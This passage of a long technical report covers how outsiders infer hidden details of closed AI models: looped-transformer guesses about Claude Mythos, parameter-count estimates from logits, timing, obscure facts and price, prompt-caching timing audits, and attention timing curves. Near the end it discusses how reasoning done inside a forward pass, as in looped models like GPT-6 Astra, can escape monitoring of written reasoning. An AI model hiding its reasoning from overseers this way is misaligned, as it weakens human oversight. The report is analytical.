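|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | All | 38.7% | 80.0% |
| Breadth-first search | Longer half (calculated) | 16% | At least 60% |
| Direct connections | All | 72.0% | 97.7% |
| Direct connections | Longer half (calculated) | 49% | At least 95% |

Mythos therefore gained at least 44 points on the longer search problems and at least 46 on the longer direct-connection problems. The second task needs hardly any sequential reasoning, because the model only has to find every mention of one name in a million tokens of text. A gain that large on such a task suggests that Mythos had become much better at using very long prompts, which would also have raised its search score.

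### Other explanations for the jump

Better long-context attention is the best-supported rival explanation, but it may not account for the whole gain. On the shorter problems, Opus 4.6 scored 95.4% when asked for direct connections but only 61.1% on searches, so it struggled with searching even when it could find the connections. Mythos may also have improved at searching.

A larger ordinary model could have made Mythos's gains without looping. Each layer gives a model another step of computation, whether or not its weights are new, and Raschka made this point about GPT-6 Astra when it was reported to be looped. Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model using about as much computation as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would need. OLMo-2-32B, an ordinary model of that size, scored 28.4% on school mathematics after training on the same number of tokens, and the looped model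 scored 28.1%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, OLMo-2-32B scored 59.5% and the looped model 31.4%. The training data differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that only a looped model could have made Mythos's gains.

Anthropic could also have trained Mythos on similar problems. GraphWalks is public, and a short program can generate any number of similar graphs with the correct answers. Anthropic discusses whether Mythos had seen the answers to several other tests, but reports no such check for GraphWalks. There is no evidence that the company trained the model for this test, but outsiders can't rule it out.

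Mythos may also have done the search in writing. Anthropic ran the test with reasoning switched on and at maximum effort, so the model could write down B and C and then look up where each led. Anthropic didn't publish how many tokens Mythos used. More tokens alone seem unlikely to explain the jump, since Opus 4.6 scored slightly better with a 64,000-token reasoning budget (41.2%) than at maximum effort (38.7%), but Mythos may have used its tokens more effectively. Because the test allowed written reasoning, it is a poor measure of how well a model reasons without writing anything down.

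God of Prompt's post also pointed out that Mythos used fewer tokens on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic reports that Mythos scored 86.9% with 226,000 tokens per task, while Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% with 1.11 million. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might well need fewer tokens, but so would a model that chose better searches and opened fewer useless pages.

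The choice of test is itself a problem, because anyone who looks through a table of large improvements has a good chance of finding one that fits a particular design. Mythos improved on every test in Anthropic's summary that gives a score for both Claude models. Its gain on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, from 42.3% to 97.6%, was even larger than its gain on the graph search, and the post listed it as another sign of looping. But GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the same olympiad and only 21.4% on the graph search. Long proofs also need many steps in sequence, so if a high score on such tasks is a sign of looping, the olympiad result suggests that GPT-5.4 is looped and the graph search result suggests that it isn't.

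Bayes' rule applies here, as it did to GPT-4's varying answers. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thought there was a 10% chance that Mythos was looped, and that a new looped model had a 60% chance of improving this much and an ordinary one had a 40% chance. The jump should then raise their estimate to about 14%. To justify much more confidence, they would need a reason to think that ordinary models rarely improve this much.

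A better test would keep the prompt the same length, forbid written reasoning, and increase the number of steps in the search. If Mythos could do many more steps than Opus 4.6, that would be good evidence of greater effective depth. But it still wouldn't distinguish 32 layers run twice from 64 layers run once.

### OpenMythos

Later in April, the developer Kye Gomez published OpenMythos, open-source code for a model built on the looped design that Gomez suspected Anthropic of using. The model has entry layers, a looped block containing a mixture of experts, and exit layers, and its sizes range from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters. According to its disclaimer, the project is a reconstruction "based solely on publicly available research and speculation."

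The rest of the project page is less cautious. It says Mythos "almost certainly has some version of" a mechanism that lets a model stop looping early on easy tokens. It also presents uneven factual recall as a known trait of Mythos that looping would explain, but cites no measurements. The page's most impressive number, that a looped model with 770 million parameters can match an ordinary one with 1.3 billion, comes from research on a design called Parcae, not from OpenMythos or Mythos.

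News coverage made the guess sound even firmer. TechBriefly ran the headline *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026), using another name for a looped transformer, often shortened to RDT. But the article quotes Gomez as saying the code would be useful "whether or not Mythos is actually an RDT."

One blogger installed the smallest version and described the results in *Architecture Verified, Mythology Intact*. The model was untrained, so its weights were random and it couldn't answer questions, but the loops worked as the published research predicts. The model's most likely next token matched the 16-loop result at 35% of positions after one loop and at 96% after twelve. One loop took 141 milliseconds and 16 took 2,071, so running time grew almost in proportion to the number of loops. An attempt at 24 loops crashed because the code stores a separate small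 adjustment for each loop and had only 16.

These experiments are useful for learning about looped transformers, but as the blogger wrote, "Nothing I did tells you anything about Claude Mythos." If OpenMythos were trained and did very well at graph search, the result would strengthen the claim that looped models are good at such tasks, but it wouldn't be evidence of which design Anthropic chose.

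### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed or denied that Mythos Preview is a looped transformer. In June 2026 it released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the architecture and parameter count of both as undisclosed.

Anthropic has come closest to the subject in a passage of its *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview about whether the model could plan something harmful without writing it down. Anthropic reports that the model can handle much longer mathematics tasks when it writes out its reasoning than when it doesn't. In a footnote to that sentence, the company says it removed some content there to protect intellectual property. If a topic doesn't appear legibly in the written reasoning, Anthropic expects any complex step-by-step thinking on that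 topic to stay within "what is possible in a single forward pass."

A forward pass is all the computation that produces one token. In a looped transformer it includes every loop, so Anthropic could have written the same sentence about a looped model or an ordinary one. The sentence is less reassuring if more reasoning fits into a single pass. A model that sends each token through 132 layers has room for more unwritten steps than one that sends it through 64, and Anthropic hasn't published how many layers each token passes through in Mythos.

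## Estimating model size after providers closed the first leak, 2026

People who suspected that Claude Mythos Preview was a looped transformer couldn't rule out that it was just a bigger ordinary model, because Anthropic hasn't published its size. In 2026 researchers published several ways to estimate the size of a closed model without the API settings that providers restricted in 2024. One uses single log probabilities and response times, another uses the model's accuracy on questions about obscure facts, and a third uses only its price.

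### Width from one score at a time

In July 2026 Ellis and colleagues presented NightVision, which starts by estimating a model's width. Like the 2024 methods, it relies on the softmax bottleneck. The earlier teams could use logit bias to find the score of any token they chose, but NightVision can get a token's score only when the model happens to emit that token. Counting the dimensions requires scores for the same tokens on many different prompts, so collecting them takes an enormous number of answers.

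The researchers tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The average error in width was 23%. Twelve estimates were within 10% of the true width, and four were exactly right, helped by rounding to a multiple of 128. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, but the worst errors, on some dense models, were 49% to 64%.

With too few answers, the estimate tends to be too low, because some dimensions don't yet stand out from the rounding noise. After about 800 billion tokens, the method had narrowed its search for the width of Llama-3.1-8B to between 1,655 and 3,077, which excluded the true width of 4,096.

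NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters. That would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens, and more than $1.6 million at the $8 per million input tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra. Carlini and colleagues found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 for $800. NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as their method even to get within 30% of the true width. Some models, including Google's Gemini 3 series, no longer return log probabilities, so this part of NightVision wouldn't work on them.

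### Depth and parameter count from response times

The timing part needs only about 10 million tokens, or $10 at $1 per million. The researchers measured how long a model took to process long prompts when it had to write almost nothing in reply, so that prefill accounted for most of the delay. In a classic transformer, attention dominates the work on very long prompts, and the time is roughly:

time = α + β × L × d × n²

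Here L is the number of layers, d is the width and n is the number of prompt tokens. The researchers found α and β from open models, where they knew L and d, and then solved for L in the model they were testing. To get the parameter count, they assumed that the layers were built like those of Meta's Llama 3. Leaving out a negligible term, this gives:

parameters = 13Ld² + 2Vd

V is the vocabulary size. The first part of the formula is close to the traditional 12Ld² rule, and the second covers the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. With the true dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the formula gives the correct total of 8.03 billion parameters.

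For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the average error was about 53% for both depth and parameter count when NightVision was given an accurate width. When it used its own width estimates, the average error in parameter count was about 65%. For smaller models, the errors were often over 100%, probably because attention didn't dominate the delay.

A 53% error leaves a wider range than it might seem to, because Ellis and colleagues measure the error as a share of the true size. If NightVision estimates 100 billion parameters and is off by 53%, the true size could be either of these:

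100 billion / 1.53 ≈ 65 billion

100 billion / 0.47 ≈ 213 billion

The second model is more than three times as large as the first. Since 53% is an average, the true size could fall outside this range. The largest model in the test had 30 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the errors would be similar at 100 billion.

A mixture of experts can cause a much larger error. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, a width of 2,048 and 30.5 billion parameters, but the formula above gives only 3.2 billion, even with the correct width and depth. That is close to the 3.4 billion it uses on each token. For open models, the researchers could look up the layer details and adjust the formula, but an outsider testing a closed model would have to guess them.

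The hardware is another unknown. The researchers ran each model on a single Nvidia chip and sent it one request at a time, whereas a commercial service may spread a large model over many chips and process many customers' requests together. When they calibrated the method on one type of chip and tested it on another, the average error was still about 50%. But their correction for the change of chip requires timing other models on the target hardware, and an outsider may not know which models share that hardware. The formula also fails for more efficient forms of attention, so the researchers had to treat the Qwen3.5 family separately.

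### Counting obscure facts

A model can work out the answer to a new arithmetic problem, but its weights have to store a fact such as the founding of Eliot, Maine, in 1810. Research on small transformers suggests that they can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that can recall more obscure facts probably has more parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) turned this idea into a test that needs only text, as Nikolić did with famous books.

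The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and a very hard one asks which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Li used six models of increasing capability to sort the questions. If the second model missed a question and the third answered it correctly, the question went into the third tier. Questions that all six models missed went into the seventh. A model's score is its average accuracy across the tiers.

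Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten raised the score by about 15.9 percentage points:

score = constant + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters)

To check the fit, Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of predictions were within a factor of three. For a closed model, Li gives a range from about a third to about three times the estimate, which should contain the true size 90% of the time if closed models behave like open ones.

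Obscure facts have an important advantage over reasoning benchmarks for estimating model size, because models of the same size keep improving on reasoning benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed parameter count. Li found almost no such improvement on obscure facts, so a new model and an old one that score the same on them should be about the same size.

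The test also seems to measure the total size of a mixture-of-experts model rather than the part it uses on each token. Total parameters explained 67% of the variation in these models' scores, and active parameters explained 41%. The test therefore complements timing, which depends more on the active parameters.

### How the scoring changed the answer

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure circulated on Twitter. Sturgeon and Chan reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) and found two serious problems.

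The first problem was in the scoring. Li deducted a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper. Small models guess more, so they had more negative scores, and raising these to zero made the models look better than they were. This flattened the line relating score to size, so a given gain in score implied a bigger gain in size, which inflated the estimates for the strongest models. The second problem was that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key. Many of these were about a researcher who shared a name with other researchers.

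Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Li replied that an AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about four days. Li also reported that other reasonable choices of scoring and calibration models gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that, for now, the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". In July Li published a revision that no longer penalises wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions.

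| Version | Treatment of wrong answers | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, April | Penalty, but no tier below zero | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Sturgeon and Chan | Penalty, negative tiers allowed | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, July | No penalty | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

Li originally chose the version that best fit the open models. Sturgeon and Chan found that a smaller penalty fit those models even better, but it gave estimates for closed models that seemed much too low to them. Scoring rules can give similar estimates for models of known size but different ones for larger models. Only a few of the open models have a trillion parameters or more, so estimates for the largest closed models depend heavily on extending the line. Sturgeon and Chan don't put much confidence in their own estimate of 1.5 trillion either. They did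 confirm that factual recall has barely improved at a fixed model size, a result that held in every variation they tried.

### Refusals, reasoning and training

Small changes in a model's behaviour can also have a large effect on the estimate. By the July formula, an extra 5 points of accuracy doubles the estimated size. With reasoning switched off, Li's estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus were:

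| Model | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion |

Anthropic may have changed the size of its models, but Li's simpler explanation for the decline is that the later versions more often refuse to answer when they aren't sure, which the test counts as not knowing. Li therefore treats estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

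Reasoning can instead raise the estimate. It raised scores by only 2.3 points on average, but it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 17.3 points. By the July formula, that increase would make the model look about twelve times as large. Reasoning may help a model retrieve facts already stored in its weights, but it doesn't add new ones.

How a model was trained can also distort the estimate. Li's method put Meta's Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion parameters when it has 109 billion, and Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion when it has 70 billion. Outsiders can recognise these errors because both companies published the weights. If a closed model had been trained as unusually, its estimate could be just as wrong without anyone noticing.

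### Estimating size from price

The cheapest method estimates a model's size from its API price and requires no requests to the model. In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti (2026) collected prices and known parameter counts from LLM Stats, whose database covered about 276 models in April 2026. They fitted a separate curve for each year's models, relating the price of input tokens to the number of parameters. The correlation between the two rose from 0.38 for models from 2024 to 0.80 for those from 2026, but the 2026 curve still explained only 58% of the variation, measured on a logarithmic scale.

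For closed models, their estimates are far higher than Li's. The table shows both, in trillions of parameters, with the uncertainty ranges in brackets.

| Model | Estimate from facts (July) | Estimate from price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 (0.33 to 3.4) | 11.5 (3.5 to 37.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 (0.24 to 2.5) | 16.5 (5.1 to 54.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 (0.50 to 5.1) | 45.9 (14.0 to 150) |
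| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.74 (0.23 to 2.4) | 45.9 (14.0 to 150) |

The ranges don't overlap for any of the four models, so for each model at least one range must miss the true size. The price-based estimates seem less believable because they require extending the curve much further beyond the largest open model in Li's calibration, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

They are also extremely sensitive to price. Claude Opus 4.6 costs twice as much per input token as GPT-5.4, and the method estimates that it is four times as large. On the 2026 curve, estimated size grows with the square of the price:

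(new price / old price)² = new estimate / old estimate

Because estimated size scales with the square of price, a 30% discount would cut a model's estimated size by about half. A provider that doubled its price to make more profit would make its model look four times as large, and one that sold at a loss to win customers would make its model look smaller. Competition between hosting companies keeps the prices of open models down. Developers of closed models face less of that pressure, so a curve fitted to open models will probably overestimate the size of closed ones.

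A model's release year can affect its size estimate more than its price does. GPT-5.2 costs $1.75 per million input tokens, less than GPT-5.4's $2.50, but the method gives an estimate of 74 trillion parameters for GPT-5.2, more than six times its estimate for GPT-5.4. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so its estimate comes from the 2025 curve.

GPT-5.2 Pro costs twelve times as much as GPT-5.2, and the same curve gives it about 145 quadrillion parameters. Premoli and colleagues say this is probably wrong and include it to show that the method fails outside the price range of their data. In Li's test, GPT-5.2 Pro scored only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.2. The two may well have the same weights, with Pro costing more because it uses more computation on each request.

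Mixture-of-experts models are a problem for this method too, since two of them with the same running cost can have very different total sizes.

### Comparing the estimates with known sizes

Ellis and colleagues did not test NightVision on any closed model, and Premoli and colleagues did not compare any of their estimates for closed models with a size disclosed by the developer. Only Li's test has been checked in anything like this way.

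Li's July list of closed models includes, apparently by accident, a model whose weights are public, MiMo-V2.5-Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Li estimated that it has about 1.4 trillion parameters, while Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives its size as 1.02 trillion. This was a fair test because Li hadn't used the model for calibration, and the estimate was less than 40% too high. The result is some evidence that the method works at around a trillion parameters, where Li had open models to calibrate it, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion.

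The other check uses a figure from Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models. In November 2025 he told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* describes as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That would give each of the older models about 3 trillion. Li's July estimates were 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, about a third too low if Musk was right. Both ranges include 3 trillion, but they run from about 0.6 to more than 6 trillion, so they would also have included a true size of 1 trillion or 6 trillion. Musk's figure was public before Li's paper, although Li did not use it in the calibration.

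For most closed models, outsiders can only compare one estimate with another. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's parameter count. Li's first version estimated it at 720 billion, while Epoch AI had estimated around 200 billion from the model's price and speed.

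## What response times reveal, 2025 and 2026

To infer a model's size from its response times, an outsider has to guess a lot about its design and hardware. Response times have been more useful for narrower questions. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used them to check whether services were reusing work from earlier prompts, and also learned something about the design of an OpenAI model. In 2026 Epoch AI measured how the delay grows as prompts get longer, and found a clear difference between models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

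### Stored prompts come back faster

Attention computes results for every token in a prompt, and many services store them for a while after answering. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the service reuses the results for that text and processes only the rest. Providers call this prompt caching. A service that has stored results for "The quick brown fox jumps" can reuse most of them for "The quick brown fox runs", but none for "A quick brown fox jumps", because the first word is different.

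A prompt that matches a stored one gets its first token sooner. This creates a privacy problem if customers share a store. One of them could send a prompt, notice an unusually fast answer, and infer that someone else had recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others had announced that they cached prompts, but other providers might have been doing so without telling anyone.

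Gu and colleagues collected two sets of response times from each service. For one set, they sent a prompt of random letters so that the service might store it, then timed a second prompt with the same beginning. For the other, they timed new random prompts, which the service could not have stored already. If a service didn't cache prompts, the two sets should have had the same distribution. They took 250 timings of each kind in random order and attributed a difference to caching only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

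They could also find out who shared the store by sending the first prompt from one account and the second from another. They tried this with two users in the same organisation and with two who had no connection. In September and October 2024, they tested 17 providers and got these results:

| Who shared stored prompts | Providers |
|---|---|
| All customers | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate; also Microsoft Azure and OpenAI for an embedding model |
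| Users in the same organisation | Anthropic; also OpenAI for GPT-4o mini |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together.ai |

The results in the second row match Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, which is good evidence that the method works. But the method missed caching at DeepSeek. DeepSeek's API reports how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, so the researchers knew their prompts were matching, yet the response times showed no significant difference. An outsider who finds no sign of caching therefore can't conclude that a provider doesn't use it.

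The researchers could not reconstruct other customers' prompts. They would have had to guess every token correctly, and checking a guess adds it to the store. They thought later work might overcome these difficulties, especially for prompts that follow a known template.

In October 2024 Gu and colleagues reported their findings to every provider where they had detected caching, and gave each at least 60 days to respond before publishing. At least five made changes, such as correcting their documentation or no longer sharing stored prompts between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

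Timing can also leak information about customers to someone watching their internet connection. Encryption hides the text sent between a customer and a service, but not the size of each packet of data or when it arrives. Gu and colleagues cite a 2024 study that partly recovered encrypted answers from packet sizes, which can reveal the lengths of the tokens, and two others that used the delays between packets. These leaks mostly concern users' conversations and reveal little about the model.

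### A model that reads in one direction

The OpenAI model in the first row of the table is text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into an embedding so that software can compare its meaning with that of other texts. A transformer that does this can be a decoder, in which each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, or an encoder, in which each token attends to the whole text. Nearly all chat models are decoders, but OpenAI had not revealed which kind this embedding model was.

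Gu and colleagues found that text-embedding-3-small responded faster to prompts that shared a beginning with a stored prompt but had a different ending. If the model is a transformer, this means it must be a decoder. A decoder computes the same results for "The bank was" in "The bank was closed" and "The bank was muddy", since later words can't affect them, so a service can reuse those results. In an encoder, the last word affects the results for "bank", so a service can't reuse them when that word changes.

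The service might instead have detected that the prompts were similar and returned the old embedding. The researchers ruled this out by checking that the embedding changed when the prompt's ending did.

This inference is much stronger than the one from GPT-4's varying answers, which a dense model could also have produced. An encoder can't reuse work in this way, so one reliable detection of such reuse rules out an encoder.

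Response times also helped to reveal how OpenAI served the model. When the researchers sent the same text repeatedly, the embeddings returned quickly differed from most of those returned at normal speed by about 0.00001 to 0.0001 in each number. Gu and colleagues suspect that the service stores embeddings with fewer digits than it uses to compute them. Some especially slow responses had yet another embedding, perhaps because a different type of chip had handled them.

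The changes that protect customers' privacy don't hide a model's design, because an outsider can run the same test using only their own prompts. To hide the design, a provider would have to stop caching or delay the fast answers. Neither seems likely now that providers sell caching as a feature. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises a 95% discount on input the service has already stored.

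### Why attention time grows with the square

The audit only had to distinguish a prompt that matched from one that didn't. Epoch AI tried to learn more from response times by measuring the shape of a curve.

In full attention, the first token attends to one token (itself), the second to two, and the last token of an n-token prompt to n. The total is:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2, or about n² / 2

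A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore has about 5 billion pairs to process, and one of 200,000 tokens has about 20 billion. The feed-forward steps handle each token separately, so doubling the prompt only doubles their work. Putting the two together gives the curve that Epoch AI fitted:

TTFT = α + βx + γx²

TTFT is the time to first token in seconds, and x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. α covers delays that don't depend on length, such as most of the network delay. β covers work that grows in proportion to length, and γ covers work that grows with the square of length. If a provider has replaced most of its full attention with a method that needs less compute, γ should be close to zero and the curve should look like a straight line.

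Epoch AI started with a difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic price long prompts. When a prompt to a GPT-5.6 model exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charges twice the usual price for input and 1.5 times the usual price for output. Anthropic charges the same price per token at any length. A company can have commercial reasons for either policy, so Epoch AI timed the models to see whether long prompts also slowed them down differently.

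### Measuring through the noise

Epoch AI tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The prompts ranged from 50,000 to 850,000 tokens for the OpenAI models and from 50,000 to 900,000 for the Anthropic models. At those lengths prefill can take many seconds, so it accounts for more of the delay than with an ordinary question. Epoch AI switched reasoning off, asked for a one-word answer, and checked that the responses used no reasoning tokens.

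Most of the remaining difficulty came from other people's traffic. Epoch AI sent its requests one at a time, in blocks that contained every prompt length in random order, so a few minutes of heavy traffic would slow prompts of all lengths rather than just one. The fit also gave each block its own baseline delay.

Caching reduced the noise in response times. Each prompt began with about 2,050 tokens that the service had already stored, followed by a number that changed every time, so the service had to process everything after it afresh. With this shared opening, the typical deviation in Sonnet 5's response times at 100,000 tokens fell from 0.32 seconds to 0.14. Epoch AI guesses that the service sends prompts with the same stored opening to the same group of machines, but it couldn't confirm this.

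Queues can only slow responses, which makes ordinary curve fitting unreliable. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve in three ways. The first gave less weight to extreme timings, the second assumed that every request had some extra delay, and the third assumed that only some did. All three fits showed similar curvature for the OpenAI models and little or none for Sonnet 5.

The table shows the results of the first method. The ranges for γ come from a related fit that Epoch AI repeated on thousands of random resamples of the data.

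| Model | Requests | α | β | γ | 95% range for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

### Eighteen seconds for a long prompt

For GPT-5.6 Sol and a prompt of 850,000 tokens, x is 0.85, and the fitted curve gives:

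TTFT = 0.59 + (11.57 × 0.85) + (10.42 × 0.85²)

= 0.59 + 9.83 + 7.53

= 17.95 seconds

The squared term accounts for about 7.5 of the 18 seconds. At 100,000 tokens it accounts for only 0.1 of 1.9 seconds, which would be hard to distinguish from noise, so Epoch AI needed very long prompts to measure it.

The curve also shows how much time extra text adds. Adding 10,000 tokens makes Sol about 0.14 seconds slower when the prompt has 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds slower when it has a million. For Sonnet 5, the same 10,000 tokens add about 0.13 seconds in both cases. Epoch AI extended the curves to 10 million tokens, where an extra 10,000 would add 2.2 seconds for Sol and still 0.13 for Sonnet 5. It describes this as a stress test rather than a forecast, since neither model accepts prompts anywhere near that long.

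A model whose response times follow a straighter line can still be slower. At 850,000 tokens, the curves give 11.2 seconds for Terra and 11.5 for Sonnet 5, which has the straighter curve. The two cross just below 900,000 tokens, so the straighter curve would give customers who send shorter prompts no reason to prefer Sonnet 5.

The evidence is weaker for Opus 5. Epoch AI says in its main discussion that both Claude models appear to have much less curvature than the OpenAI models, but in its appendix it correctly calls the Opus result inconclusive. Opus 5's response times scattered around the curve by about 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.3 for the other three models. The data are consistent with a straight line but also with a curve as strong as Terra's, because the range for Opus's γ includes both zero and 8.03, the estimate for Terra. When Epoch AI removed the separate baselines for each block,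 the estimate for Opus fell from 1.58 to −0.22.

### Astra and the two versions of Sol

Epoch AI later timed three newer OpenAI models. Response times for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model when it came out in September 2026, still curved clearly upward as prompts got longer, with a γ of 11.6 (95% range 8.6 to 16.2). The fitted curve gives about 27 seconds for a prompt of 850,000 tokens, including 8.4 seconds from the squared term.

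GPT-6 Sol behaved much like GPT-5.6 Sol, but its replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a γ 59% lower than GPT-6 Sol's. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). The last two rows of the table below split the delay at 850,000 tokens into the squared term and everything else.

| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
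| γ | 11.70 | 4.77 |
| Delay at 50,000 tokens | 1.32 s | 2.34 s |
| Delay at 850,000 tokens | 17.43 s | 15.14 s |
| Squared term at 850,000 tokens (calculated) | 8.5 s | 3.4 s |
| Everything else at 850,000 tokens (calculated) | 9.0 s | 11.7 s |

On the longest prompts, the squared term fell by about 5 seconds but the rest of the delay rose by 2.7 seconds, so the newer model was 2.3 seconds faster. On the shortest prompts, it was a second slower. Epoch AI doesn't give uncertainty ranges for these figures, but a fall in γ of this size would be hard to explain as noise if the measurements were about as precise as those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

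OpenAI could have caused the fall in γ by changing the model. Replacing three in five full-attention layers with layers whose work grows only in proportion to length would have reduced γ by about 60%. But OpenAI could instead have kept the same attention design and changed the chips or software.

### Design, chips or software

OpenAI changes its serving system often. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the low-level routines that run on its chips. This and other work on those routines cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI also routes requests partly by chip type and prompt length. If long and short prompts go to different machines, an outsider's curve may combine measurements of two systems. If a provider sent its longest prompts to its fastest chips, the curve would look flatter than it would from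 the model's design alone.

A provider can also sell the same model at two speeds. The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI had begun selling a fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol for twice the price, with up to 2.5 times lower latency and "no change in intelligence". If every part of prefill became 2.5 times faster, γ would fall by 60%, almost exactly the drop from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol.

A general speed-up can't fully explain the change in GPT-6.1 Sol, because it would also have reduced the rest of the delay, which went up. Attention must have become faster relative to everything else, either through a new attention design or through software that speeds up attention specifically. OpenAI also halved the price of stored input with GPT-6.1 Sol. Some attention designs that need less computation also store less data per prompt, so the lower price is consistent with a new design, but OpenAI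 may have just wanted to attract customers who reuse long prompts.

The same comparison makes the result for Sonnet 5 more convincing. Its β of 13.1 is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.6, so Anthropic doesn't seem to be running it on hardware that is faster at everything. Yet even the top of the range for its γ would add only 0.9 seconds at 850,000 tokens, compared with 7.5 seconds for Sol. Epoch AI concludes that the two companies made very different choices about how their models process long prompts, and that full attention contributes much less to the delay in Claude. For Sonnet 5, this seems the most likely explanation. The curve doesn't show which lower-compute attention design Anthropic used.

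OpenAI probably doesn't use full attention in every layer either. In a traditional layer of width d, each token needs about 12d² multiplications for the weights. Attention needs about 2d more for each token it looks at. In a prompt of n tokens, a token looks at n/2 others on average, which comes to nd, so:

attention work / other work = nd / 12d² = n / 12d

With a width of 8,192 and a prompt of 850,000 tokens, attention would take more than eight times as much arithmetic as everything else. In GPT-5.6 Sol's curve, the squared term is smaller than the linear one. This is only a rough argument, because slow data transfer between chips could inflate the linear term, but the gap is large. OpenAI has used attention that takes less computation before, in its open gpt-oss models, which Epoch AI notes have layers with a limited window.

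Without a correction for attention that takes less compute, NightVision would estimate that a model with a curve like Sonnet 5's has hardly any layers. Even with that correction, response times can't distinguish 32 layers run twice from 64 different layers, so they can't show whether a model is looped. Raschka discusses the idea that GPT-6 Astra is looped as an architecture rumour, and Epoch AI's measurements neither support nor contradict it. Astra's β is 77% higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and its γ is 12% higher. If Astra just ran Sol's layers twice on the same machines, both should be 100% higher. But OpenAI could have changed the layers, the attention and the chips between the two models, and any of these changes could hide the effect of a loop or produce the same numbers without one.

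## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that leaves no text, September 2026

The guess that Claude Mythos was looped started from a test score. With GPT-6 Astra, a leak about the design came first, and outsiders then tested how much the model could do without writing out its reasoning. They found that it could do far more than OpenAI's earlier models, but the reason is much less clear.

### The leak and OpenAI's reply

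On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the company had built the model with recurrent depth, another name for looping. The article, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, credits the technique with improving Astra's performance but warns that Astra and models like it will reveal less of their thinking. The claim came from an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, The Information added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself, but that the concern was that other developers might take the technique much further.

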